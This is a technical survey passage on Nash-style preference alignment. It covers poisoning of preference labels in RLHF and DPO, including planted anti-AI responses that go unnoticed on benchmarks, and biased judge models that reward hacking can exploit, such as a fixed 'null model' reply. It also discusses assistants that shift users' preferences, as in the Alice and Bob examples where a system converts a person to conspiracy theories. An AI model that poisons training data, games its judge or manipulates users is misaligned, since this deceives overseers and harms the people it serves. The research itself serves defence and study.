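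Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, analyse how many comparisons an attacker must add to make training end near a chosen target policy. For reward-model RLHF with a KL penalty, the number depends on the strength of the penalty, the distance between the target and the reference policy, and the honest data in the dataset. Under attack, DPO tends to stay closer to the reference policy than RLHF does, and the difference grows as the target moves further away. The analysis assumes a very capable attacker who knows the whole training set-up and can find a pair of responses that differ in whatever way the attack requires.

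According to Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, this theory implies that the number of added comparisons must grow in proportion to the original dataset. They study an attacker who can only flip existing labels, and prove that reaching the target exactly takes at least

‖g†‖ / (2β) flips

Here g† is the gradient of the DPO loss on the honest data, evaluated at the target policy, and β is DPO's penalty parameter. The length of g† measures how hard the honest data pull the policy away from the target. The loss is a sum over comparisons, so doubling a dataset without changing its make-up roughly doubles both this pull and the minimum number of flips. Making that many flips is necessary but may not be enough, because an attacker limited to existing pairs may be unable to reach some targets at all. In experiments on the Stanford Human Preferences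 dataset, success depended heavily on how the pairs differed from one another. Both theories cover simplified policies whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of fixed features, apart from normalisation.

Two experiments from October 2026 tested real language models. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10 percent of the preference pairs in a DPO run favoured a response hostile to AI over a similar one without the hostility. Before training, a Pythia model preferred the planted response in 6.5 percent of the poisoned pairs, and a Qwen model in 1.3 percent. After training, they preferred it in 98.7 and 99.6 percent. The poisoning also affected responses to new prompts, but only to a limited extent, perhaps because DPO can make the planted response more likely relative to the alternative without making the model write it often. Both models still improved on the ordinary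 HH benchmark, so a developer watching that score would not have noticed the poisoning.

*DPOison-VL* (2026) poisoned 8 percent of the pairs used to train a 2-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. On two of three tasks, the attack was highly successful by the second pass through the data and remained so after three more passes. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed high throughout. Neither experiment involved a preference game.

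### Limiting the influence of each label

One defence is to discard the comparisons that would do the most harm if their labels were flipped. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) calculate how much flipping each label would change the training gradient. For the simplified policies in their theory, this depends only on how much the two responses differ, so developers can calculate it without knowing which labels are false. The method removes the K pairs with the largest effect, where K is the most flips the developer expects. A softer version gives those pairs less weight instead.

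Removal loses information because it discards the pairs whose responses differ most. Removing K of N pairs changes the average gradient on clean data by at most 4βK/N. If K is 1 percent of N, that is 2 percent of the largest gradient any single pair could contribute. In tests on three preference datasets, full removal helped most when the flipped labels were concentrated on high-impact pairs.

This defence would not protect the 51–49 majority. All 100 labels compare the same two responses, so they have the same potential effect, and the method has no basis for choosing which to drop.

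Another option is to change the loss function. Suppose a preference model assigns a 99 percent probability to people preferring A, and a false label favours B. The usual logarithmic loss is then 4.6, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 100 percent. Squared error is 0.98 and can never exceed 1. *SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses squared error for this reason and extends the method to preference games.

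### Guarantees for a game with corrupted labels

In the game version, Zhou and colleagues first fit a preference model to the labels and then run self-play on unlabelled responses. Each label has a probability α of coming from an arbitrary source instead of an honest rater. They measure the result by the duality gap, which is zero at equilibrium and 0.4 when the strongest opponent wins 60 percent of the time. Apart from terms that shrink as the data grow, and a logarithmic factor, the gap is at most proportional to

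C · √α

Because of the square root, even a small amount of corruption can raise the bound considerably. Cutting the bound by a factor of ten requires a hundred times fewer false labels. Zhou and colleagues suspect that a better proof would remove the square root. The effect is indeed linear for a single pair of responses, where flipping 2 percent of the labels moves the share favoring one response by two points.

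The factor C measures coverage, or how well the reference policy's responses represent the comparisons that matter. It is large if the reference policy rarely produces the equilibrium's responses or those of a possible rival. For example, suppose the reference policy produces the equilibrium's only response 10 percent of the time and a possible rival's only response 1 percent of the time. C is then at least 1 / (0.10 × 0.01) = 1,000. Ignoring constants, the bound is uninformative unless fewer than about four labels in a million are false. Any particular full-length answer from a language model has a far lower probability than those in this example, so the guarantee has little practical use.

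The game has a disadvantage because it needs data with broader coverage. When the Bradley–Terry formula holds, it can be enough for the data to cover the policy developers hope to learn. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proves that this is not enough for general preferences, even if the learner is choosing between only a few candidate preference models. To know that nothing beats a policy, developers also need reliable comparisons with its rivals, which gives an attacker more comparisons to poison.

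Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, prove similar results for a different kind of game. Several agents, such as autonomous vehicles, act over several steps in a shared environment. Each comparison records which of two complete sequences of events is better for each agent. An attacker may inspect the dataset and rewrite a share ε of it, including the events themselves. The method estimates a separate reward for each agent, using a technique that resists outliers. It then looks for a joint policy with a small Nash gap, which is the sum of what each agent could gain by changing only its own behaviour.

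| Coverage assumption | What the data must represent | How the Nash gap grows with ε |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Every direction in which outcomes can differ | Almost in proportion to ε |
| Unilateral | One equilibrium, and every change a single agent could make to it | In proportion to √ε |

With 1 percent corruption, ε is 0.01 and √ε is 0.1, so weaker coverage can make the error about ten times larger, other things being equal. Both bounds also grow with the number of agents. Finding these equilibria is computationally intractable, so Nika and colleagues add a faster algorithm for a looser kind of equilibrium in which agents may coordinate their actions. They ran no experiments. One step of their uniform-coverage proof comes from earlier work by Mandal and colleagues on single agents. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) argues that the earlier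 results are either suboptimal or have gaps in their proofs, though it isn't clear that this affects the borrowed step.

The theorems don't carry over directly to two language-model policies. They assume each agent's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with rewards that are weighted sums of known features. If the reward is assigned to a single response, preferences can't cycle and the game reduces to reward maximisation. If it is assigned to a pair of rival responses, raters would have to compare one pair with another, which is not how developers collect preference data. In both kinds of game, though, the data must cover an equilibrium's rivals.

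### What has been tested on Nash-style training

Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct test in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*. They call a policy a "fragile consensus" when its advantage rests on margins too slim to distinguish from noise. Their remedy resembles a robust lottery, but it guards against the least favourable preference model within a set distance of the estimated one, instead of the least favourable mix of groups. Reducing a 60–40 majority to a tie takes about 100 times as much of that distance as it does for a 51–49 majority, so the method mainly discounts narrow leads.

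For example, suppose there are two responses and no KL penalty, and the true share preferring A could be up to ten points above or below the estimate. At an estimated 51 percent, the robust policy chooses A 55 percent of the time, and two flipped labels lower this to 45 percent instead of zero. At 60 percent or more, it always chooses A. This makes the policy more stable, but it also gives the less popular answer more often when the labels are honest and the majority is narrow.

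Ahmed and colleagues compared their method with Nash-MD. In small games with known preferences, their method had a better worst-case result on every prompt. In a task of choosing among continuations of film reviews, most of the altered preference models favoured it. On summarisation, outside language models preferred it in five of six configurations. But the researchers altered the preference model directly instead of planting false labels in its training data. An attacker who concentrates on one topic could push the learned preferences well outside the range that the method allows for.

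No published experiment appears to have poisoned preference labels and then trained a language model on them by self-play or another Nash method, so the robustness of preference games to poisoning is untested. Results for DPO on a fixed dataset are weak evidence about it, because self-play keeps producing new responses for the poisoned preference model to compare. This could spread the attacker's influence to responses that no rater saw, but it could also produce responses that the preference model prefers to the planted one.

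## When one judge model stands in for a population

Even when people label honestly, self-play produces new responses in every round, far more than people could compare, so a judge model supplies the preferences instead. In theory, P(y ≻ y′ | x) is the share of people who prefer y to y′, but training uses the judge's output in its place.

The mathematics is the same wherever the preference probabilities come from. Zeng and colleagues describe the preference model as an estimate of the choices of a "certain oracle", meaning whoever or whatever labelled the dataset. The guarantee that no rival wins more than half the time therefore applies to the judge's preferences, and to people's preferences only as far as the judge predicts them correctly.

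### What supplies the preferences in practice

For the original NLHF experiments, Munos and colleagues prompted a language model with 3 billion parameters to act as an expert rater choosing between two summaries. They converted its output into a probability and then trained it on 92,820 human comparisons. On test pairs where the human judgments were confident, the model agreed with people about 78 percent of the time at best, compared with 76 percent for a reward model of the same size.

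Later methods mostly used ready-made judges. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPPO, in which PairRM, a ranking model with only 0.4 billion parameters, compares several responses from the current policy. Training then raises or lowers each response's probability according to its win rate. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) used a much stronger judge. In its practical version, GPT-4 Turbo rated every response and also wrote answers that were compared with the policy's own.

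More recent work still uses small rankers and scalar reward models. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) assume a general preference oracle in their theory of multiplayer games, but their experiments used ArmoRM, a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters, as the oracle. *S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) kept PairRM and adjusted its outputs. Ahmed and colleagues (2026) also used PairRM in their summarisation experiment.

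| Method | Source of preferences during training | Can its preferences form a cycle? |
|---|---|---|
| NLHF, 2024 | Language model trained on human comparisons | Yes |
| SPPO, 2024 | PairRM | Yes |
| Direct Nash Optimization, 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo ratings of single responses | No |
| Multiplayer games, 2025 | ArmoRM scores of single responses | No |
| S-SPPO, 2026 | PairRM, adjusted for similar responses | Yes |
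| Robust Nash Alignment, 2026 | PairRM, plus a range of alternatives | Yes |

When the judge gives each response a single score, the response with the highest score beats all the others. The unpenalised equilibrium then always gives that response, as a reward maximiser would, and calling the scores a preference oracle adds no information about people.

The rating step in Direct Nash Optimization also discards information about how much people disagree. In the version that Tsai and colleagues rebuilt, a pair of responses normally enters training only if their ratings differ by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 6, and the higher-rated response is then treated as certain to win. A response that 60 percent of people prefer can therefore produce the same training data as one that 99 percent prefer.

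### The NLHF summarisation experiment

A language model often does the final evaluation too. Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise text, using either a reward model or several versions of the preference game. They asked PaLM 2 Large, a much larger Google model, to compare 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of trained models. The table shows how often each Nash variant beat the reward-model RLHF baseline according to the judge used in training and according to PaLM 2. The training judge's figures include the KL penalty.

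| Nash variant | Training judge | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD, 12.5% weight on the reference policy | 76.9% | 59.8% |
| Nash-MD, 25% weight | 75.2% | 51.9% |
| Plain self-play | 74.1% | 48.9% |
| Nash-MD, 75% weight | 34.0% | 28.4% |
| Best response to the reference policy | 16.7% | 14.8% |

The weight is the reference policy's share in the blended opponent. With PaLM 2 as the judge, the best variant clearly beat the baseline and plain self-play roughly tied with it. But Munos and colleagues compared 12 Nash models with a single baseline, and only two scored above 50 percent by more than the sampling error of about 2.3 points. Picking the best of 12 after seeing the results also makes the winner look better than it is. They say the experiment does not show that either method is superior, partly because the two approaches depend on different learned models of preference.

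Self-play's advantage of 24 points over an even split disappears when PaLM 2 replaces the training judge. Some of that drop may come from the KL penalty in the first column, and some may occur because the baseline never trained against the original judge. The drop still shows that a win rate from the training judge can be a poor guide to a different evaluator's preferences, and PaLM 2 is itself only a substitute for human readers.

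The weakest model in Munos and colleagues' experiments, which trained only against the reference policy, probably did poorly because its training simply fell short of its objective. They suggest it may have engaged in "preference hacking" by exploiting its judge, but a model that does this should score well with that judge and badly with others. This one had the lowest score against the reference policy under both judges, with 93.3 percent from the training judge and 94.3 percent from PaLM 2, even though its training was meant to maximise the first figure.

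### Which errors change the equilibrium

A judge can get every probability badly wrong and the unpenalised equilibrium will still be the Condorcet winner, as long as the judge gets every majority direction right. This follows from the condition that Shi and colleagues proved for Condorcet consistency. If 51 percent of people prefer A to B and the judge returns 99 percent, the equilibrium is A either way. Their proof uses only the comparisons that involve the Condorcet winner, so the judge can even get the direction of the others wrong.

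But the judge has to get all of those comparisons right, and with six responses there are five. A judge that was right 78 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right only 29 percent of the time. With ten responses, the figure falls to 11 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, because real errors are not independent and judges do better on lopsided comparisons. But they show why respectable accuracy on each pair doesn't imply that the game usually finds the majority's favourite.

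When preferences form a cycle, the equilibrium also depends on the size of each margin. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 55 to 45. Each response then has probability 1/3 at equilibrium. Now suppose the judge wrongly estimates that A beats B by 65 to 35, which raises that margin from 10 points to 30. Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the probabilities of A, B and C become 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. The judge's error about A and B nearly doubles C's probability, even though its estimates for both comparisons involving C were correct.

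People would notice getting answer C 60 percent of the time, but they would hardly notice the loss in win rate. Under their true preferences, the best reply to the new mixture is B, which wins only 52 percent of the time.

A judge's errors in comparing paraphrases can be more damaging. Suppose 51 percent of people prefer A to B, 51 percent prefer B to A′, and 50.1 percent prefer A′ to A, where A′ is a rewording of A. B's share of the true equilibrium is about 5 percent. If the judge puts the preference for A′ over A at 98 percent but is otherwise correct, B's share rises to 96 percent, so exaggerating the preference between two wordings of one answer nearly eliminates that answer.

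A judge's overconfidence also matters when preferences contain no cycle, if the objective includes a KL penalty. Suppose the reference policy gives responses A and B equally often, the penalty is τ = 0.1, and 51 percent of the population prefers A. With an accurate judge, the trained policy gives A 52.5 percent of the time. If the judge returns 99 percent instead, that rises to 99.3 percent, so the penalty no longer keeps the policy close to an even split.

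### When the order of the responses matters

Most theory about preference games assumes antisymmetry, meaning that the probability of preferring A to B and the probability of preferring B to A add up to one. If a judge returns 65 percent for A over B, it should return 35 percent for B over A. A judge that reads one response after the other may violate this assumption, because its answer may change when the order changes.

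Smith consistency depends on the judge model, because its output must also meet the symmetry condition from Shi and colleagues. They point out that several models in use do not guarantee antisymmetry, including PairRM and those used by Munos and colleagues and in the SPPO paper.

An example adapted from their proof shows what can go wrong. A, B and C beat one another in a cycle by 65 to 35, and each beats a fourth response, D, by 51 to 49. The judge is biased against whichever response comes first:

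| True share who prefer the first response | Judge's output |
|---|---|
| 65% | 55% |
| 51% | 50.3% |
| 49% | 48% |
| 35% | 25% |

For every pair of responses, the judge favors the one that the majority prefers. Suppose that training always puts the policy's response first and that comparing a response with itself gives 50 percent. Against an opponent that mixes A, B and C equally, answering A scores (50 + 55 + 25)/3, or 43.3 percent, and so does answering B or C. Answering D scores 48 percent. D scores at least 48 percent against any opponent, so the equilibrium policy always answers D, even though a majority prefers each of the alternatives to it.

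Developers can repair this by running the judge in both orders and averaging the first output with one minus the second. For A against B, the example gives (55 + 75)/2 = 65 percent, the true share. For D against A, it gives about 48.9 percent, close to the truth, and D then drops out of the equilibrium. The repair doubles the judge calls but enforces antisymmetry for any judge. It doesn't correct errors that are the same in both orders, such as a preference for longer responses.

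### How a flaw in the judge becomes the winning answer

If the judge wrongly favours one response over every alternative, that response is the Condorcet winner of the judge's game, and the unpenalised equilibrium always produces it. Optimising preferences directly can therefore still lead to reward hacking, which Munos and colleagues hoped it might avoid.

Suppose one response to a prompt sounds confident but is vague, and 70 percent of people prefer each of the nine alternatives to it. The judge adds 1 to the log-odds of confident-sounding text. The log-odds of a 30 percent share are −0.85, so the judge's log-odds become 0.15, and it prefers the vague response to each alternative with a probability of about 54 percent. An equilibrium policy therefore always gives the vague response. A policy trained to maximize the reward from a reward model with the same bias would also give it.

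The best argument for the game is that its payoffs have a limit. A reward model can give a strange response a reward 10 points above everything else, or 100. A preference model can do no more than return 100 percent. If the other responses tie with one another, the regularised equilibrium can multiply the odds of an exploit, relative to any alternative, by at most

exp(1 / (2τ))

At τ = 0.1, that is a factor of about 148. With the same penalty, a 10-point error in a reward model gives a factor of exp(100), or about 10⁴³. An exploit that appears in one in a million of the reference policy's responses would therefore stay rare in the game but make up nearly all responses under the reward model.

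This protection depends on a strong penalty. In their summarisation experiment, Munos and colleagues set τ to 0.008 for the Nash models, which allows a factor of about 10²⁷. Developers can also get a similar limit without a game by capping the rewards in ordinary RLHF.

Experimental evidence is mixed. Wu, Sun and colleagues report that when PairRM supplied the preferences, repeated rounds of DPO and a related method, IPO, tended to lower performance on other benchmarks, while SPPO's gains carried over. Chen, Zhu and colleagues found that SPPO can also degrade with this kind of judge. In the comparison by Wu, Huang and colleagues, with ArmoRM supplying the training preferences, SPPO raised a Gemma model's score from 50.2 to 56.0 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0 but lowered it from 45.0 to 43.9 percent on Arena-Hard, a drop small enough to be noise. These results don't show that SPPO is especially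 easy to exploit, but they also give no reason to think that a game-theoretic objective prevents a policy from exploiting its judge.

### Length, position and a judge's own output

The bonus for confident-sounding text in the example was invented, but language models that act as judges have well-known biases. Tsai and colleagues cite studies that found judges tend to favour longer responses, responses in certain positions, and text they wrote themselves.

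In their own experiments, three rounds of training with GPT-4o as the annotator raised the average length of a Llama model's answers from 2,237 to 3,786 characters. A Mistral model's average rose from 1,375 to 7,506, even though conciseness was one of the qualities GPT-4o had to rate. About 5 percent of the Llama model's final answers reached or nearly reached the length limit, which cut some of them off.

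The judge may not be the only cause, because DPO-style training can also widen the gap between good and bad responses by making outputs longer. Length-adjusted win rates rose too, from 6.8 to 18.4 percent for Mistral, so at least some of the gain seems to come from something other than length. But the adjustment is a statistical correction to the evaluating model's choices, and people did not check whether the longer answers were better.

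The effect of an answer's position is hard to separate from the effect of its quality in this setup. The annotator received all six candidate answers in a single query, always in the same order, with the teacher's answer last. Any preference for the last position would have favoured the teacher every time. Shuffling the candidates would have turned this bias into random noise.

GPT-4o was both the teacher and the annotator, so it was rating its own answers. Tsai and colleagues expected it to overrate them, and lowered the required rating gap from two points to one when a student's answer beat the teacher's. They note that the ratings alone aren't enough to tell whether the teacher's high scores came from bias or better answers.

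A judge's bias towards its own output can also extend to other models. Tsai and colleagues report that, in a 2026 study by Li and colleagues, judges favoured models trained on data from the judge itself or a related model. The preference-leakage score, which measures this effect, averaged about 24 percent when the judge had generated the training data and about 3 to 9 percent when the judge and the data generator only belonged to the same family. This matters for the rebuilt Direct Nash Optimization because GPT-4o was both the judge and the data generator.

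Replacing the annotator gives a rough idea of how much the results depend on this overlap between annotator and evaluator. When Llama 3.1 70B rated the answers instead of GPT-4o, the smaller Llama model kept 62 percent of its length-adjusted gain against GPT-4o and 45 percent against an older GPT-4 model. When Mistral Large rated the answers, the Mistral model kept 82 percent of its gain against GPT-4o. The lost gains could reflect worse ratings or less similarity to the evaluator's style. GPT-4o still did the final evaluation, and Tsai and colleagues did not record which model wrote the teacher's answers in these runs.

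If a judge preferred its own output to better human work, a preference game would reward the policy for writing like the judge. People who prefer the human version would have no way to correct this during training.

At the extreme, a response can win without answering the question. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Zheng and colleagues built a "null model" that returns the same text for every prompt. They designed the text to exploit the evaluator, and it achieved a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0. If a preference game used that evaluator as its judge and the policy generated the text, self-play would strongly reinforce it.

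### Cycles and disagreement that come from the judge

A judge can also produce cycles of its own. Ahmed and colleagues tested PairRM on summaries written by language models and found that 1.4 percent of triples formed a cycle. The closest Bradley–Terry model's probabilities differed from PairRM's by an average of 3.1 percentage points.

These cycles come from one model with fixed weights. They may reflect cycles in the human data or be errors, and the count doesn't show which. If they are errors, the equilibrium mixes responses because the judge is inconsistent, not because people want different things. The low rate also suggests that preference games and reward models trained on PairRM's choices will often favour the same response.

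A judge that stands in for a population should also predict how many people disagree. Munos and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, a judge trained on individual choices learns the true share of people who prefer each response in a pair. Accuracy doesn't measure how close a real judge comes to that share. Suppose people split 60–40 on every pair. A judge that always predicts 60 percent for the majority's choice and one that always predicts 99 percent both have 60 percent accuracy against a random rater's choices. Logarithmic loss distinguishes them, averaging 0.67 for the first judge and 1.85 for the second.

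Testing a judge on individual questions requires several raters for the same pair. Community Alignment has prompts with several raters, but HH and PRISM do not. Even with ten raters, the standard error on a single evenly split comparison is about 16 percentage points. Researchers would therefore have to group many comparisons and check, for example, whether people split about 60–40 on those where the judge returned 60 percent. Without such a test, a judge's 51 percent could mean either that people are divided or that the judge can't predict which response they would prefer.

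### Panels of judges

Using several judges can reduce errors that they don't share. If three judges each choose the right direction 78 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, their majority is right about 88 percent of the time. If all three favour longer text, they make the same mistake, and taking the majority doesn't correct it.

Judges can disagree a great deal. In the summarisation experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, three outside language models compared summaries from a robustly trained policy with those from Nash-MD. One version of the robust policy won on 70.8 percent of prompts with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, 57.7 percent with Gemma 4 and 49.2 percent with Nemotron 3. With only one judge, a researcher could have reported anything from a clear win to a tie.

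The three figures average 59.2 percent, but this is not an estimate of how many people prefer the robust policy. Three models that each predict the typical reader's preference may disagree because they make different errors. They may also agree on a question that divides people. A panel represents a population only if its members represent different groups of people and each member is weighted by the size of its group, and both conditions require data about individual raters.

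Combining judge models by majority vote can create cycles even if each judge is consistent, just as pooling people's rankings can. A preference game would then mix the responses, but the variety would reflect differences among the models rather than among people.

### Calibrated judges

Chen, Zhu and colleagues tackle one specific error. They found that PairRM often returns extreme probabilities for two responses that mean almost the same thing. SPPO treats these probabilities as exact targets, so the policy works hard to separate responses that hardly differ. Their method, S-SPPO, measures the similarity S of two responses with a separate model and moves the judge's probability towards one half:

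calibrated P = 1/2 + (1 − S) · (P − 1/2)

For a pair with S = 0.95, the method reduces a judge's 98 percent preference to 52.4 percent. It also keeps the policy's internal representations of the two responses apart. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached a length-adjusted win rate of 47.5 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, and Chen, Zhu and colleagues report that it avoided the decline they saw with SPPO.

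The correction would only partly help in the paraphrase example. If A and A′ have a similarity of 0.95 and the other pairs have 0.5, B's share falls from 96 to 71 percent, when it should be about 5 percent. The formula shrinks the small true margins as well as the large false one.

People should sometimes prefer one of two similarly worded answers. For example, two medical answers may differ only in whether the dose is 5 or 50 milligrams. If the similarity model rates them as nearly identical, the correction removes most of a preference that matters. And when two answers are clearly different but people split 51–49, the formula leaves much of the judge's false confidence in place. The formula adjusts the judge's confidence to how similar the texts are, but a preference game requires confidence that reflects how much people disagree.

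The correction also keeps the game constant-sum only if the original judge is antisymmetric. If the judge's scores for the two orders add up to 1 + e, the corrected scores add up to 1 + (1 − S) · e. The error is smaller but not zero, so developers would still need to average the scores from the two orders.

### Guarding against a judge's errors

A robust game allows for errors in the judge by optimizing for the worst case within a chosen range of error. Ahmed and colleagues built 60 small artificial games containing cycles with one very narrow margin and two wide ones, so a slight error could reverse the narrow one. When training and testing used the same range, robust training raised the worst-case result by about 1.6 to 4.9 percentage points over Nash-MD.

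A policy trained for the largest range of judge error was too cautious when the test allowed only a small error, and it did worse than Nash-MD in all 60 games. Developers therefore need a reasonable estimate of how wrong the judge is, and they could easily underestimate a shared bias towards length or confident wording.

### Risk-sensitive games

Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, object to the use of averages. A policy that wins often but occasionally writes something terrible can have the same average win rate as one that is always acceptable. Their risk-sensitive preference games give more weight to bad outcomes.

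Suppose an opponent chooses equally among three responses. Response X wins 60 percent of comparisons against each of them. Response Y wins 90 percent against two of them and none against the third. Both average 60 percent, so they are equally good replies in the ordinary game. Conditional value at risk, a common risk measure, averages only the worst outcomes. For the worst third, X scores 60 percent and Y scores zero, so a risk-sensitive player chooses X.

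Horwitz and colleagues prove that self-play with a KL penalty still works under such measures, even though they remove the zero-sum structure that self-play usually relies on. If a bet pays 1 or 0 with equal probability, the worst half of outcomes is 0 for the person who receives the payment and −1 for the person who makes it. These sum to −1, while the averages sum to 0. Self-play still works because adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the risk measure, so both players face the same problem. The game then has a single equilibrium, in which they use the same policy. The proof again assumes an antisymmetric judge.

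They report that risk-sensitive training improved safety scores, including on types of harm left out of training, without a statistically significant drop in the preference win rate. This is encouraging for reducing rare failures that the judge can recognise.

The method is less useful when the judge itself is wrong. In the main version, risk comes from variation in the opponent's responses, so an answer that exploits the judge consistently looks safe. The vague answer in the earlier example wins about 54 percent of the time against every alternative, so the risk measure hardly penalises it.

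This version also doesn't protect a 49 percent minority. Without a KL penalty, always giving the Condorcet winner remains an equilibrium however cautious the players are, because the opponent's responses don't vary and any other response loses to the Condorcet winner. Horwitz and colleagues also describe risk measures that apply across groups of raters, which could change this result. But the judge would then have to predict each group's preferences separately, because a single probability for the whole population doesn't contain that information.

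## When the model changes the preferences it is trained on

The payoffs of a preference game, the probabilities P(y ≻ y′ | x), stay fixed while the policies train, and the guarantee that no rival wins more than half the time applies only to those probabilities. But a deployed model can change them. People who read its answers every day may come to like that kind of answer or tire of it, and some of them will be among the next round of raters.

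### Preferences as part of the environment

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem by extending the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. In the standard version, the agent takes an action a in a state s, reaches a new state, and earns a reward from one fixed function. In a dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), the person who judges the results has a changeable state too. This cognitive state, θ, covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the agent's actions can affect it:

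T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

T is the probability of reaching the new state s′ and the new cognitive state θ′. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function, so a person may dislike an event now and approve of it later.

In one of their examples, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Its developers have trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. So the assistant soothes her, and she goes back to eating fast food without guilt. She ends up sincerely satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made the original request.

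In a second example, an assistant can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Before he believes them, he values exposure at −100, and afterwards at +100. If leaving him alone is worth 0, three exposures score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximizes the sum of his reactions at the time of each exposure will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

The original Bob would never want to see this material, but the converted Bob always would. No policy is best by both standards, and we can't tell from the numbers which Bob's preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same numbers. If the assistant exposed Bob to difficult music that he grew to love, many people would welcome the change.

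### Eight standards for judging influence

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for choosing which preferences count. They define a policy as influencing someone if it makes that person's preferences develop differently than they would if the AI did nothing.

The table uses two more of their examples. In one, Derek, a character they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. In the other, a recommender system can show clickbait, which attracts users now but loses their trust later.

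| Standard | Whose preferences count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | The system converts Bob if it plans three steps ahead |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to everything that happened | The system converts Bob even if it plans only one step ahead |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | If Bob already believes the theories, the system keeps him that way; it also makes Derek an unhappy poet |
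| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | The system still pushes Derek into poetry, and can't help people improve on their natural development |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, provided the AI leaves their development unchanged | The system may be able to do little or nothing, and can't influence people in helpful ways |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | The system shows clickbait |
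| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose, and pursuing those preferences can still lead the person away from them |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | In Bob's case, the system can only do nothing |

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, stands for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if it does at least as well as inaction by every reward function the person could come to have:

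EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ

EU_θ is the expected total reward, evaluated under θ. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD selects one that can't be improved for one θ without making it worse for another. This permits influence that every version of the person would accept, such as good teaching. But inaction always passes, and it may be the only policy that does when the versions disagree sharply.

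These toy examples prove that each standard can fail, but they don't show how often. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF for language models to final reward, because raters judge a response after reading it. If the response changes a rater's preferences, the rater judges it by the new ones. A preference game that learns from the same labels has the same weakness.

### How a narrow majority can grow

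Carroll and colleagues suggest that θ could also describe the pooled preferences of a group. The payoff of a preference game then becomes P_θ(y ≻ y′ | x), where θ depends on the responses people have read from earlier policies.

Suppose a share p of people prefers response A to response B, and people gradually come to prefer the answer they see more often. After each round of training and deployment, the share changes as follows, within the limits of 0 and 100 percent:

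new p = p + 0.2 · (π(A) − 0.5)

Suppose there is no KL penalty. If 51 percent prefer A at the start, the equilibrium policy always answers A, and the share preferring A rises to 61 percent, then 71 percent, and reaches 100 percent after five rounds. If 49 percent prefer A at the start, the policy always answers B, and the share preferring A falls to 39 percent, then 29 percent, and eventually to zero.

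A difference of two percentage points at the start therefore decides what everyone ends up wanting. In both cases, each policy is an exact equilibrium for the preferences people held when developers trained it, so the equilibrium condition gives no reason to prefer one outcome to the other.

A judge model's wrong prediction can also become true if the policy trained on it changes people's preferences. Suppose 51 percent of people prefer A, but the judge predicts that most prefer B. The policy then answers B, which lowers the share preferring A to 41 percent, so most people now do prefer B. A developer who then checked the judge against new labels would find its prediction correct.

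A KL penalty slows this process but doesn't stop it. With an evenly split reference policy and τ = 0.1, the share takes six rounds instead of one to reach 61 percent. Near an even split, each round multiplies the majority's lead by about 1 + 0.05/τ, so the lead grows for any τ. Reward-model RLHF has the same problem. At τ = 0.1, its first round moves the share by 2 points, compared with 0.5 for the game.

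### Equilibrium and stability

An equilibrium policy suits the preferences people held when they supplied the labels. It is stable only if it also leaves those preferences unchanged. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey on models that change the data they are meant to predict, defines a stable pair as a population that has stopped adapting to the model and a model that is best for that population.

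Whether retraining reaches a stable pair depends on how people respond. The next table compares three possibilities. In each, 51 percent of people initially prefer A, and any KL penalty uses an evenly split reference policy.

| How people respond in each round | Share preferring A in the long run, no penalty | Share preferring A in the long run, with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| They move towards the answer they see, as above | 100%, or 0% if the first policy wrongly answers B | 100%, reached more slowly |
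| They do the same, but also return halfway to their original preferences | 71%, or 31% if the first policy wrongly answers B | 51.7% at τ = 0.25 |
| They tire of the answer they see and move away from it at the same rate | Alternates between 51% and 41% | 50% at τ = 0.1 |

In the second row, shares of 71 and 31 percent are both stable without a penalty, so requiring stability doesn't single out one outcome either. A large original majority is safer because if 75 percent had originally preferred A, even a policy that always answered B could lower that share only to 55 percent. A would still have a majority, so retraining would restore it as the policy's answer.

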